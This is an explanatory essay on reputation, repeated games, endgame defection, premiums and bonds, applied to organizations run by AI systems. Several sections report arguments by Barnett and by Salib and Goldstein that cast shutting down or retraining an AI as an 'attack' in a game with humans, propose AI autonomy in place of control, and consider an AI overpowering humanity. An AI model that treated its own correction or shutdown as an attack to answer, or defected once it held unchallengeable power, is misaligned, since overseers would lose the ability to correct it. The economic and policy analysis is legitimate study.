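# Reputation, repeated games and endgame defection by AI-run organizations

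## How the prospect of future dealings restrains an organization

An organization that expects to keep dealing with customers, lenders and governments has a reason to keep its word, because a bad reputation would lose it future business. Economists study this incentive with repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again. Repeated games are part of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. People disagree about whether the prospect of future dealings would also restrain organizations run by AI systems. The doubt is greatest when an organization expects the dealings to end soon, or when breaking its word once would win it power that no one could take back.

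An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make the day-to-day and strategic decisions, whoever legally owns it. Hadfield and Koh (2025) report in *An Economy of AI Agents* that OpenAI divides AI progress into five stages. The last is systems that can work as entire organizations, two stages beyond agents that act for a user over several days. Small trials have already begun, including an AI-run shop in San Francisco.

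An organization's reputation is what others expect of it based on its record, together with the future business that depends on that expectation. Defection is betraying others for gain when they rely on one's good conduct.

### One deal and many deals

The standard model of the temptation to defect is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and do worse than if both had stayed silent.

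In commerce, often only one side can cheat. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, describes a seller who chooses between high and low quality and a customer who cannot judge the quality before paying. Honest trade earns each of them 5. If the seller delivers low quality, the seller earns 10 and the customer loses 5. If the customer doesn't buy, both get nothing. In a single sale the seller would do better by cheating. The customer knows this and doesn't buy, so both end up worse off than if they had traded honestly. The same problem arises with loans, where the borrower can repay or default, and with a company's disclosures to its investors.

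Repetition helps because customers can now respond to cheating. Suppose they buy for as long as the seller has never cheated, and leave for good the first time it does. Game theorists call this rule the grim strategy. A seller who cheats gets 10 once and nothing afterwards. A seller who stays honest gets 5 now and 5 in every later period, and at an interest rate of r per period those later payments are worth 5/r today. The two choices are worth the same when 5 + 5/r = 10, or r = 100 percent per period, and honesty is more profitable at any lower rate.

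In this account, customers can punish a seller without a court by no longer buying from it. They lose nothing by doing so, because they expect a seller with a bad record to keep selling bad goods and would rather avoid it anyway. This makes their threat easier to believe than one that would hurt the person carrying it out.

The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. If the players care enough about the future and their dealings have no fixed end, any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior from which no player gains by departing alone. Everyone keeps to the pattern until somebody breaks it, and from then on the others hold the offender to that lowest payoff. A player who cares enough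 about the future would lose more from this punishment than they could gain by breaking the pattern.

The threat is again the weak point, because punishing an offender may also hurt the punishers. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that the result still holds despite this, even when players value later payoffs less than present ones. With two players, each keeps the other's payoff low for a set number of periods after any breach, and then both return to the old pattern. With three or more, and under a further technical condition, the players who carried out the punishment receive a reward afterwards.

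One can conclude less from the theorem than its fame suggests. It shows that lasting cooperation is possible, but also that a great many other patterns are. For example, the seller's game also has an equilibrium in which the seller produces low quality in every period and customers never buy. Rasmussen even calls it meaningless to claim that a particular behavior arises in equilibrium when a game repeats forever. A prediction that AI-run organizations will deal honestly therefore needs a further argument for why they and their customers would settle on the honest pattern.

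### The restraint condition

One inequality can combine patience, survival and the risk of exposure. Suppose a firm earns h in profit each year while it behaves well, and has one chance to defect for an immediate extra gain of g. Others find out about the defection with probability q. If they do, the firm earns nothing from then on.

A unit of profit next year is worth less to the firm than a unit now, both because money could earn interest at rate r in the meantime and because the firm may not be there to collect. If it survives each year with probability s, the discount factor, which is the present worth of a unit of next year's profit, is

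δ = s / (1 + r).

The continuation value V is the present value of all the profit the firm expects if it goes on behaving well:

V = hδ + hδ² + hδ³ + … = hδ / (1 − δ).

A firm that defects gains g for certain and loses V with probability q. Honesty pays if

g ≤ qV.

This is the restraint condition. Rasmussen makes the same basic comparison, between a one-time windfall and a stream of lost profit, for a seller whose customers always discover the cheating and who faces no other risk of going out of business. Setting q and s to 1 reproduces that case. With h = 5 and an extra gain of 5, the condition becomes 5 ≤ 5/r, so r can be at most 100 percent, as before.

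If a firm earns 10 a year, the interest rate is 5 percent and the firm has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, δ is about 0.905 and V is 95, or nine and a half years' profit. If the chance of survival is 50 percent, V falls to about 9, less than one year's profit. The table adds two more cases and gives the largest gain the firm would pass up when others discover only three defections in ten.

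| Yearly chance of survival (s) | Continuation value (V) | Largest gain deterred at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 165 | 49.5 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 28.5 |
| 0.80 | 32 | 9.6 |
| 0.50 | 9.1 | 2.7 |

So a fairly secure firm, with V at 95, would still take any gain above 28.5 if its chance of exposure were 0.3. The chance of survival affects V more here than the interest rate does. Doubling the interest rate to 10 percent lowers V to about 63, while reducing the chance of survival from 95 to 80 percent cuts V by two thirds.

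The assumption that an exposed firm earns nothing afterwards overstates the power of reputation. A firm that keeps half its business after a scandal risks only half of V, so the largest gain it can be deterred from taking also halves.

The chance of exposure, q, depends on whether there are records of past conduct and whether they identify the right party. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents can sustain cooperation when institutions keep such records, because others can then see bad behavior and punish it. They also observe that these records depend on systems of identity and registration, which exist for people and companies but not yet for AI agents. If customers cannot tell which agent cheated them, q is low however angry they are.

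The condition is also difficult to apply to AI systems because it measures gains and losses in profit and assumes that whoever runs the organization wants profit over many years. Hadfield and Koh accept that AI agents are optimizers, much like the agents in economic models, but add that no one can be sure what they are optimizing. A system that cared only about this quarter's sales would act as if δ were close to zero, even if it ran a company with excellent prospects. A system with an aim other than profit would weigh both the gain and the loss by that aim, and outsiders who looked only at the company's accounts would misjudge what could restrain it.

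### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

So far the dealings have had no fixed end. Suppose now that the seller and the customer will meet exactly three times, and both know it.

In round three there is no future trade to lose, so V is zero and any gain from cheating breaks the restraint condition. The seller would supply poor goods, and the customer foresees this and does not buy. Round three will therefore bring no sale whatever the seller does in round two, so good conduct in round two protects nothing. The seller would cheat then too, and the customer again does not buy. The same reasoning applies to round one. Two parties who reason this way earn nothing, although three honest sales would have earned each of them 15.

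This reasoning, from the last decision back to the first, is called backward induction. The last-period problem is the loss of restraint in the final round, where it begins, because an organization has no future dealings left to lose. Lengthening the game to a hundred rounds doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument applies with more steps.

The result depends on the customer's foresight as well as the seller's. Suppose customers keep buying until somebody cheats them, and a firm like the one above (h = 10, r = 5 percent, s = 0.95) has a single chance to cheat for a gain of 15, with exposure certain. The firm would not cheat with two more years of trade ahead, worth about 17, but would with only one, worth about 9. Restraint then fails only near the end. Customers who look ahead would leave before that point, which removes the future profit that kept the firm honest in earlier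 years, so restraint fails in those years too.

An uncertain end does not have this effect. If the dealings have the same small probability of stopping each year, the two sides never know that a round is the last, so backward induction has no starting point. A firm with a 5 percent chance of failing each year will almost surely fail some day, but as long as it survives, its expected remaining life stays at about twenty years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash already treated a fixed chance of ending as equivalent to a rate of interest in his comments on a draft of the first prisoner's dilemma experiment. This equivalence is how survival enters δ.

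Rasmussen warns that uncertainty about the end is not always enough to sustain cooperation. If the parties know that their dealings will stop at some unknown moment before a certain date T, the maximum time remaining shrinks to zero as T approaches, and the game behaves like one with a fixed end. If a company's licence expires for good in thirty years, for example, that date is on strict logic enough to start the unravelling of cooperation, even if the company will probably fail long before then.

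### The chain store paradox

Few people can accept that conclusion when they see it worked out at length. The economist Reinhard Selten built an example to show this. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If the competitor comes in, the chain earns 2 by sharing the market or nothing by starting a price war.

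A price war in the twentieth town would deter no one, because no competitors remain, so the chain shares the market. The nineteenth competitor knows this, so it sees that a fight in town nineteen could not change what happens in town twenty. The chain therefore shares there as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All twenty competitors enter, and the chain earns 40.

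A chain that ignored this argument and fought early entrants could do much better. If its willingness to fight kept the first seventeen competitors out and it shared the market only in the last three towns, it would earn 91. Even if it had to fight price wars with ten competitors before the next seven stayed out, it would earn 41. The reputation here is for toughness rather than honesty, but in both cases an organization's conduct benefits it only by shaping what others expect it to do later.

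In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) described a "disturbing disagreement" between game-theoretical reasoning and plausible behavior, and thought that explaining human strategy would require some theory of limited rationality. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes his later remark that mathematically trained people see that the induction is valid but still refuse to be guided by it. Selten said that he too would fight if he were in the chain store's place.

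The earliest experiments were consistent with this. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash's explanation was that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves.

People may cooperate before a known end to their dealings because reasoning back from that end takes too many steps for them. If so, an AI system running an organization may stop cooperating sooner than a human manager would, because it can complete the reasoning. A rival explanation is that each side has some small doubt about the other's motives. In models with such doubt, reputation can sustain cooperation despite a known end, even among perfect reasoners.

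### Three views

Some hold that reputation is enough, because an organization that expects to last has so much future profit to lose that it will keep its agreements. Others hold that reputation works only when the organization has something large enough at stake, such as a price premium, a sunk investment or a bond (money that it deposits in advance and loses on proven misconduct), because V is often too small or q too low otherwise. The most pessimistic view is that restraint ends once a single defection gives an organization such lasting power that no one can punish it. The condition then fails even if q equals 1 and everyone learns of the breach.

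## The view that reputation keeps long-lived organizations honest

The optimistic view starts from the fact that firms often outlast the people who run them. A manager who will retire next year has little to lose from a scandal, but the firm may have decades of trade ahead. Economists who study reputation also have answers to two difficulties from the previous section: repeated games have bad equilibria as well as good ones, and cooperation can unravel backward from a known last round.

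### A firm outlives its managers

In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), the economist David Kreps asked how people can rely on a firm in situations that no contract covers. Employees and suppliers cannot list in advance everything that might go wrong, so they have to trust the firm to act fairly when something does. The firm earns that trust by following a rule simple enough that outsiders can tell whether the firm has kept it, even in a case nobody foresaw. Kreps saw corporate culture largely as such a rule. A firm will sometimes follow the rule at a loss, because a visible exception would damage the reputation on which its later business depends.

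Reputation can keep a firm honest even if the person in charge does not care about the distant future. Suppose the seller from the earlier example, who earns 5 from an honest sale and 10 from cheating, will own the firm for one year and then sell it. A buyer will pay for the firm only if its record is clean, and will then pay the value of the later honest sales, which is 5/r today. The owner therefore compares 10 with 5 + 5/r, as an owner who stayed forever would.

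Jacques Crémer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) addresses the case of salaried managers, who have no firm to sell. It describes an organization whose members serve limited, overlapping terms. In a team of ten, for example, one member might retire and one join every year. A member who works puts in effort worth 5 a year and produces 20, which all ten share equally. The worker gets back only 2 of that 20, so working is a loss of 3 for anyone who considers only that year.

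Suppose everyone works except the member in their final year, whom nobody can punish later. The nine workers produce 180, and each of the ten members receives 18. If any other member shirks, everyone stops working for good. A member who shirks in the ninth year gains 3 but gives up the 18 they would have received in the tenth year without working. Younger members would lose even more. Backward induction cannot start because the team has no last period, even though each member knows their own. If all ten retired on the same day, the team would have a last period and cooperation would collapse.

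A firm run by successive versions of an AI model only partly resembles this team. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) notes that software companies routinely replace old versions of their products, so turnover is likely. But if a company moves all its work to a new version on one day, the whole team retires at once. Running many copies of the old version doesn't help, because Salib and Goldstein argue that copies with the same goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. To get Crémer's result, a company would have to let old and new versions work side by side and retire them in stages.

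The outgoing version would also need something to lose. Crémer's ninth-year member behaves well because of a reward in the tenth year. A version that cares about the firm's profit no matter who runs it is already in the position of Kreps's owner and needs no overlap with its successor. A version whose retirement would cut its aims short has a last-period problem at every upgrade. One advantage AI systems have over human recruits is that a new version could read a complete record of what its predecessor did.

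### A small doubt can sustain cooperation almost to the end

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), by Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, contains the best-known model in which each side has a small doubt about the other's motives. The four economists assumed a small chance that a player does not calculate but follows tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. A calculating player then has a reason to imitate tit for tat, because defecting would reveal that it is calculating and end the cooperation. They proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game.

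In the seller's game, for example, the seller meets a new customer in each of a hundred rounds, and every customer knows the seller's whole record. The seller has a 1 percent chance of being a type that never cheats. Otherwise it is an opportunist that wants the largest total profit. A customer gains 5 from an honest sale and loses 5 from a dishonest one, so a customer buys only if honesty is at least as likely as cheating.

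An opportunist would cheat in the last round, so the customer buys only if the estimated chance of facing the honest kind is at least 1/2. In the round before, if the estimate is below 1/2, an opportunist sometimes cheats but delivers good quality just often enough that a good delivery raises the next customer's estimate to 1/2. The total chance of good quality is then twice the chance of facing the honest kind, so this customer buys if the estimate is at least 1/4. The threshold is 1/8 with three rounds left and (1/2)ⁿ with n rounds left. The opportunist has no reason to cheat as long as the estimate is high enough for the next customer to buy anyway.

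With a 1 percent chance, honest trade is certain in the first 93 rounds, and in a game of a thousand rounds it would be certain in the first 993.

| Chance that the seller is the honest kind | Final rounds in which it might cheat |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 |
| 1 percent | 7 |
| 0.1 percent | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 20 |

An AI system that could do the backward induction effortlessly would still cooperate for most of this game if its customers thought it might be honest by disposition. In this model, however, the temptation to cheat is the same in every round. A seller with a single chance to gain 1,000 by cheating would take it even in the first round, since a hundred honest sales bring only 500. The result also depends on the kind of doubt customers have. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that other small doubts, suitably chosen, can support almost any outcome the folk theorem allows.

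Drew Fudenberg and David Levine obtained a stronger result for patient firms in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). Suppose each customer places a large order if honesty seems at least as likely as cheating, and otherwise a small order, which still reveals how the firm behaves. Whenever the firm is honest with a customer who thought cheating more likely, the estimated chance that it is the honest kind more than doubles. If that estimate starts at 1 percent, six small orders filled honestly raise it above 64 percent, so at most six customers will place small orders. A firm patient enough to ignore the profit lost on those six orders can therefore earn almost as much as if it could publicly bind itself to honesty.

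This is true in every equilibrium, including those that start with distrust, so it supplies the missing reason why a firm and its customers would settle on the honest pattern. But the result depends on the small orders, because if doubtful customers bought nothing, the firm could not prove itself and the equilibrium without trade would survive. A new AI-run organization would be in that position if nobody would try it.

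### Reputations fade when conduct is hard to see

The models so far assume that customers always know whether the firm cheated. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson studied what happens when customers see only results, which depend partly on luck. They found that a firm cannot permanently maintain a reputation for conduct it would abandon if customers knew its motives.

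Suppose one item in ten is defective when the firm takes care and three in ten when it does not. A customer who is 99 percent sure that the firm always takes care will still be about 97 percent sure after receiving a defective item. An opportunist with this reputation therefore loses little by occasionally taking less care. But if it does so a quarter of the time, 150 items in a thousand will be defective instead of 100. Over a long record, that difference is too large to blame on luck, so customers eventually learn what sort of firm they are dealing with.

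This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine, who valued the firm's profit as of the start. The more patient the firm, the later its reputation fades and the less the eventual loss reduces that value. But the fading does suggest that an old firm with an excellent name may be less careful than a young one that still has to convince people.

The usual reply is that real firms change. If new managers of unknown character may take over at any time, customers never become certain about the firm, and it has to keep demonstrating its honesty. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson themselves thought that lasting reputations needed some such source of new uncertainty. A company that regularly replaces the AI model running it would create plenty of uncertainty, possibly too much. For the firm with V at 95 in the previous section, the profit at stake would fall to about 9 if its model had an even chance of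 being replaced each year and customers disregarded everything that happened under the old model.

Contracts can also make misconduct easier to see. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, gives the example of a seller whose fruit arrives in poor condition because the truck's air conditioning failed. If the contract promises good fruit, the bad fruit may harm her reputation even though she did her best. If it sets a lower price for bad fruit, her reputation suffers only if she refuses to honor that price. Customers can recognize a refusal much more easily than carelessness, as long as both sides agree on the state of the fruit.

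Some services are harder to handle this way. MacLeod points out that research usually fails, so one failed project is weak evidence of how hard anyone tried. He concludes more generally that repeat business is not usually the most efficient way to enforce an agreement, and that better courts can often raise total output.

In some small communities, reputation has nevertheless worked with little help from courts. MacLeod cites Avner Greif's finding that medieval Maghribi merchants relied on their community to stop traders from running off with the goods they carried. Salib and Goldstein accept that neighbors can keep order informally, but expect an economy with advanced AI to be too large and impersonal to work without formal law. The optimists about AI therefore rely on courts and property rights as well as reputation.

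### Self-interested AI systems under law

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett applies this reasoning to AI systems that don't share human goals. Research on *AI control* aims to keep such systems from gaining dangerous autonomy. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which Barnett published in 2024, instead proposes granting AI agents the autonomy they ask for, with the aim of bringing them into the legal system.

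Barnett compares AI agents with corporations and with states at war. He thinks self-interest predicts how corporations and states behave better than anything else, yet institutions have made their ambitions fairly useful to everyone else. In his account, people developed property, contracts and finance by trial and error and became morally attached to them later. Most people don't plan frauds because frauds tend to fail, and where cheating does succeed, as when students use chatbots for schoolwork, it spreads. He expects rational AI agents to follow the rules for the same practical reasons.

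Humans still run corporations and enforce the law against them, which weakens the comparison with AI-run organizations. Many police officers and judges care about the rules themselves and will uphold them even when doing so is somewhat against their own interests. The record of corporations shows that such people can restrain a ruthless organization, but it is much weaker evidence about a society whose officials are AI systems as self-interested as the organizations they supervise.

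In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson had already argued for relying on law. He observed that the same law protects everyone, so people can live safely among strangers whose values they do not share. Robots that relied on this law to keep the peace among themselves would put it at risk by robbing humans. In terms of the restraint condition, an AI-run organization that cheated a helpless customer could still lose the trust of other AI-run organizations, which are not helpless, but only if they took the cheating as a sign of how it would treat them. If they all regarded humans as a separate case, they would not trust it any less for robbing one.

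Salib and Goldstein are less optimistic about the starting point. They think that under present law, humans and capable AI systems with conflicting goals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and shutting down or retraining the AI system counts as a human attack. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to sue in.

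Their solution is to give AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, hold property and sue for damages. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it would have gained by attacking.

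The calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein state would in general only increase the number of trades required. But with a fixed discount factor δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough. With one trade a year, hardly any organization is that patient. With one trade a day, trade would still be worth more than an attack at a yearly discount rate of up to about 24 percent, including the risk of not surviving. Salib and Goldstein say the 5,000 is only illustrative, but in general each year's trade has to be large compared with what an attack would win.

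The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 however late it attacks, as if the attacker lost everything it had earned from trade. This matters most in the appendix, where the game lasts three rounds, each trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. Three trades are worth 12, so both sides cooperate even in the final round. But a player who kept the 8 from two trades and then attacked would finish with 18, so the last-period problem would return. Salib and Goldstein do say in a footnote that cooperation emerges only if the number of rounds is not fixed in advance.

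Several studies of human conflict support a link between trade and peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. These findings make it plausible that trade lowers the appeal of violence, but few of the groups involved could have hoped to remove the other side for good.

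### Premises about AI systems and their partners

The case depends on AI systems having aims that last long enough for future trade to matter to them. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi, who also supports property rights for AI systems, says such rights make little sense for current models such as Claude 4.5 Opus. He would reserve them for systems whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations.

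Humans must also continue to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI systems became better at every task. In their example, a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers, and which is short of computer chips, would gain by hiring people to maintain its servers, because doing that work itself would use chips it needs for finding primes. If energy were the scarce resource, people would be competing with the system for what it needed most, and it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

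Even when trade is worth more than conflict, each side will trade only if it expects the other to do the same. In Salib and Goldstein's final model, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. They recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak and humans could exploit them instead. Humans would sacrifice that advantage by granting the rights, which would make the grant a credible sign that they intend to keep trading.

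Finally, the courts have to survive even if a party turns against them. Salib and Goldstein concede that no party can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce its contracts. They limit their argument to moderately powerful AI systems, whose attacks on humans could fail. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might not need trade or fear the courts.

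## The view that good conduct must be backed by something to lose

If honest trade earns a firm very little, it can still do best by cheating, even with a spotless record and many years of trade ahead of it. Many economists therefore hold that reputation restrains a firm only as long as its stake, meaning whatever it would forfeit if others caught it defecting, is larger than what it would gain by defecting.

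### Why honest firms must charge more than their costs

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modeled a market with conditions that favor reputation. Customers freely share everything they know, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all in the next period, and it cannot return to the industry under a new name. Klein and Leffler found that firms would still cheat if competition pushed the price of high-quality goods down to the cost of making them.

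At that price an honest firm earns no more than it could in any other business, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers foresee that it will cheat, as they would in a single sale, so they pay only for the lowest quality they can check before buying, and high quality disappears from the market.

A price above cost solves this problem because it gives the firm a stream of extra profit to lose. Klein and Leffler call the extra amount a kind of "protection money" that customers pay for honest performance. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large it has to be. Suppose a firm sells one item per period at price p. High quality costs c to make, and the lowest quality it could pass off as high costs c₀. If r is the interest rate over the time buyers take to notice poor quality, the profit from staying honest forever is worth

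(p − c)(1 + r) / r.

A firm that cheats earns p − c₀ once and then leaves the market. Honesty pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means that

p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

In Shapiro's model, the price settles at c + r(c − c₀), because new firms would enter if it stayed higher. If high quality costs 10 and low quality 6, the price is 10.4 when r is 10 percent and 12 when r is 50 percent. At a yearly interest rate of 10 percent, r reaches 50 percent if buyers take a little over four years to notice a drop in quality.

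If buyers notice poor quality only some of the time, r must be divided by the probability that they notice it. The risk that the firm will not survive also raises the price, because 1/δ − 1 then replaces r.

Klein and Leffler considered an effect that Shapiro's simple formula leaves out. Low quality is cheap to make, so a firm that has decided to cheat will also try to sell as much as possible, and a higher price therefore makes both cheating and honesty more attractive. They showed that some price will still keep the firm honest if the extra output is less than 1/r times its normal sales, or 20 times at an interest rate of 5 percent. The table applies both models to the same costs of 10 and 6.

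| Situation | Lowest price that keeps the firm honest |
|---|---|
| r = 10 percent | 10.40 |
| r = 50 percent | 12.00 |
| r = 10 percent, buyers notice three times in ten | 11.33 |
| r = 5 percent, even chance of surviving each period | 14.40 |
| r = 10 percent, a cheat can sell 5 times as much | 13.33 |
| r = 10 percent, a cheat can sell 10 times as much | 50.00 |
| r = 10 percent, a cheat can sell 11 times as much | none |

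Few factories could expand elevenfold before customers noticed. Klein and Leffler make an exception for money, which costs almost nothing to produce, so no premium may be enough to keep a private issuer honest. An AI-run organization that sells advice or software could be closer to this case than a factory is. It could serve many more customers by renting more computers, and careless work may need less computing than careful work. But it would still have to find those customers before they learned that its work was careless.

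The premium would be tiny for services that buyers can judge at once. If they buy every day and notice poor work the same day, then at a yearly rate of 10 percent, r is under 0.03 percent and the premium in the example is about 0.001. The difficult cases are faults that stay hidden for years, as they can in software or scientific research.

Minimum standards reduce the premium by limiting how much a seller can save by cheating. If a regulator banned the cheapest products and c₀ rose from 6 to 8, the premium at r = 50 percent would fall from 2 to 1. Shapiro points out that this benefits people who want high quality but hurts those who would have been content with the cheaper product.

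### How competition turns premiums into sunk investments

A price above cost should attract new firms, and their competition would normally drive it down. In Klein and Leffler's model the price cannot fall, because customers take a lower price as a sign that the seller means to cheat. Firms instead compete by spending money, until the premium is only a normal return on what they have spent.

Firms spend the premium on things that would be worth little to anyone else, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. In Shapiro's model, a new firm's investment is the loss it makes while proving itself. Nobody trusts it yet, so it sells its first item for 6 although the item cost 10 to make. At an interest rate of 10 percent, its later premium of 0.4 per period is worth exactly the 4 it lost. A trusted firm can therefore look very profitable even though its owners have earned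 no more than they could have elsewhere.

The money spent on a sign is gone whether or not the firm cheats. Klein and Leffler accept that such past costs do not directly affect later conduct. They argue that a firm would not have spent the money unless it expected large future premiums, which it would lose by cheating. Costly advertising can therefore reassure customers even if it contains no information about the product.

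Equipment and buildings can also serve as a stake if they are hard to resell. Klein and Leffler's example is a franchise chain that owns the land under each shop and leases it to the shopkeeper, who pays for the fixtures. A shopkeeper who lets standards slip can lose the lease and the fixtures with it. A firm that rents everything for short periods can walk away without losing anything. An AI-run organization that has no premises, licenses its model and rents computers by the hour could do the same, so it would need a higher premium or some other stake.

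### What premiums and relationships are worth in practice

It is hard to check whether real premiums are large enough. Rao and Monroe (1996), in *Causes and Consequences of Price Premiums*, found no systematic evidence that such premiums existed, because outsiders seldom know a product's true quality or what it cost to make. They also doubted two of Klein and Leffler's assumptions, arguing that most sellers who cheat can find new customers who haven't heard about it, and that buyers almost never know a seller's costs, so they cannot tell a premium from inefficiency.

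Contrary to the usual idea of a brand, Rao and Monroe concluded that a seller with a valuable brand should need a smaller premium than an unknown seller, because it already has a lot to lose. They cite a study in which products that shared a brand name with other products were consistently cheaper than products that did not. This fits their argument, but lower costs at large companies could also explain it.

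Experiments avoid the problem of hidden costs. *Discretionary Latitude and the Nature of Relational Contracting* (Wu and Roe, 2007), a preliminary paper, reports on laboratory markets in which 216 people made 1,313 trades. In some markets, buyers could punish poor quality only by ending the relationship. They paid generous prices and kept returning to the same sellers, much as Klein and Leffler would predict. In others, buyers could also change the price after seeing the quality. They reduced it in 58 percent of trades, the generous prices largely disappeared, and the two sides together earned more. A payment that the buyer can still withhold also gives the seller something to lose, and it seems to be cheaper than a permanent premium.

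The best field evidence comes from Kenya's rose exporters. *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) covers 189 pairs of growers and foreign buyers who traded without court-enforceable contracts. Roses spoil quickly, so a buyer could always refuse to pay and claim they had arrived in bad condition. A grower could break a promise to deliver and sell the roses at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices jump before Valentine's Day.

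Macchiavello and Morjaria used these auction prices to estimate what a relationship was worth. If both sides kept their word in the most tempting week of the year, the relationship must have been worth at least as much to them as the roses would have fetched at auction that week. This minimum averaged 3.8 times the pair's normal weekly sales. The grower's own stake was about 1.6 weeks of sales.

These figures are minimums, but some evidence suggests that the true values were not much higher. When auction prices in that week were 1 percent above the seasonal norm, pairs traded about 0.94 percent fewer roses. This is close to what one would expect if pairs were already trading as much as their trust allowed, although the estimate is imprecise. If so, these relationships could deter cheating for a gain worth a few weeks of sales, but not for one worth a year of sales. The calculation assumes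 that a cheat would get away with it for only one week.

Relationships became more valuable as the two sides completed more deliveries. After the disputed election of December 2007, violence kept about half the workers away from farms in the affected regions, and growers had to choose which buyers to supply. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that growers did most to supply buyers they had known for a moderate time. New relationships were not yet worth much. The oldest buyers, Macchiavello and Morjaria argue, were already so sure of the grower that one missed delivery would hardly change their minds. This resembles the way reputations fade in the model by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson.

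### Bonds

A bond can make up the difference when future trade is worth too little. Take the firm with V at 95, and suppose it could gain 200 by cheating, with an even chance of exposure. It would expect to lose only 47.5. If it first deposits a bond B that it forfeits when exposed, the restraint condition becomes

g ≤ q(V + B), so B ≥ g/q − V = 400 − 95 = 305.

A bond of at least 305 therefore makes honesty pay. If the chance of exposure were only 0.1, the bond would have to be at least 1,905.

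Bonds also work at the end of a firm's life, when premiums fail. Klein and Leffler note that no premium is high enough if everyone knows which period will be the firm's last. A bond of 400 would still restrain the firm in that last period, even though V is zero, as long as the holder keeps the money until customers have had time to check what they bought.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, applied similar reasoning to officials who might take bribes. The government would pay officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose money if dismissed, and would recover the expense by charging them a fee when they take the job. If a bribe of 10,000 has a one in five chance of discovery, an official must stand to lose at least 50,000 to be deterred. The fee works like a bond that honest officials earn back through their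 pay. Becker and Stigler also suggested giving enforcers a share of the compensation that victims claim, which makes honest enforcement more profitable.

The builder of a large project often has to provide a surety bond, in which a surety company promises to pay the client or get the work finished if the builder defaults. After a default, the company tries to recover its losses from the builder. In proof-of-stake blockchains such as Ethereum, the people who check transactions deposit cryptocurrency, and the software destroys part of the deposit if they sign two conflicting records.

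Whoever holds a bond may be tempted to keep it. If a customer held the 305 and could invent a complaint, with an even chance that a court would detect the lie, the customer would need a stake of 610 to stay honest. Klein and Leffler recognize that franchising has this problem, since the chain might end a lease just to get the fixtures. The economist Oliver Williamson, who compared such stakes to hostages, argued that the best hostage is something the giver values but the holder has no use for. Destroying a forfeited deposit follows this principle because nobody gains by making a false accusation, but it leaves real victims without compensation.

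Many firms also cannot afford a bond large enough to restrain them. A firm that earned 10 a year and saved all of it at 5 percent interest would need 19 years to accumulate 305. A surety company can guarantee the bond, but this puts the surety's money at risk, and the builder loses only what the surety can recover. The main restraint on a builder with few assets is the surety's power to refuse the next bond, which again depends on the builder wanting future business.

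Bonds tie up more money when faults are slow to detect. If a fault may take ten years to appear, the holder has to keep the bond for that long, and a firm with several contracts a year would soon have many bonds tied up at once. Blockchain deposits avoid the delay because two conflicting signatures are themselves proof of a fault, but no such proof exists for a careless audit or misleading advice.

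### What an AI system could lose

A bond restrains only someone who would mind losing the money. If an AI-run organization deposits 305, the deposit gives its human owners a reason to choose and supervise the AI system carefully, but it gives the system a reason to behave well only if the system's own aims depend on the organization's money. The same is true when an AI agent posts a deposit on a blockchain, which it can easily do because software can control cryptocurrency without being a legal person.

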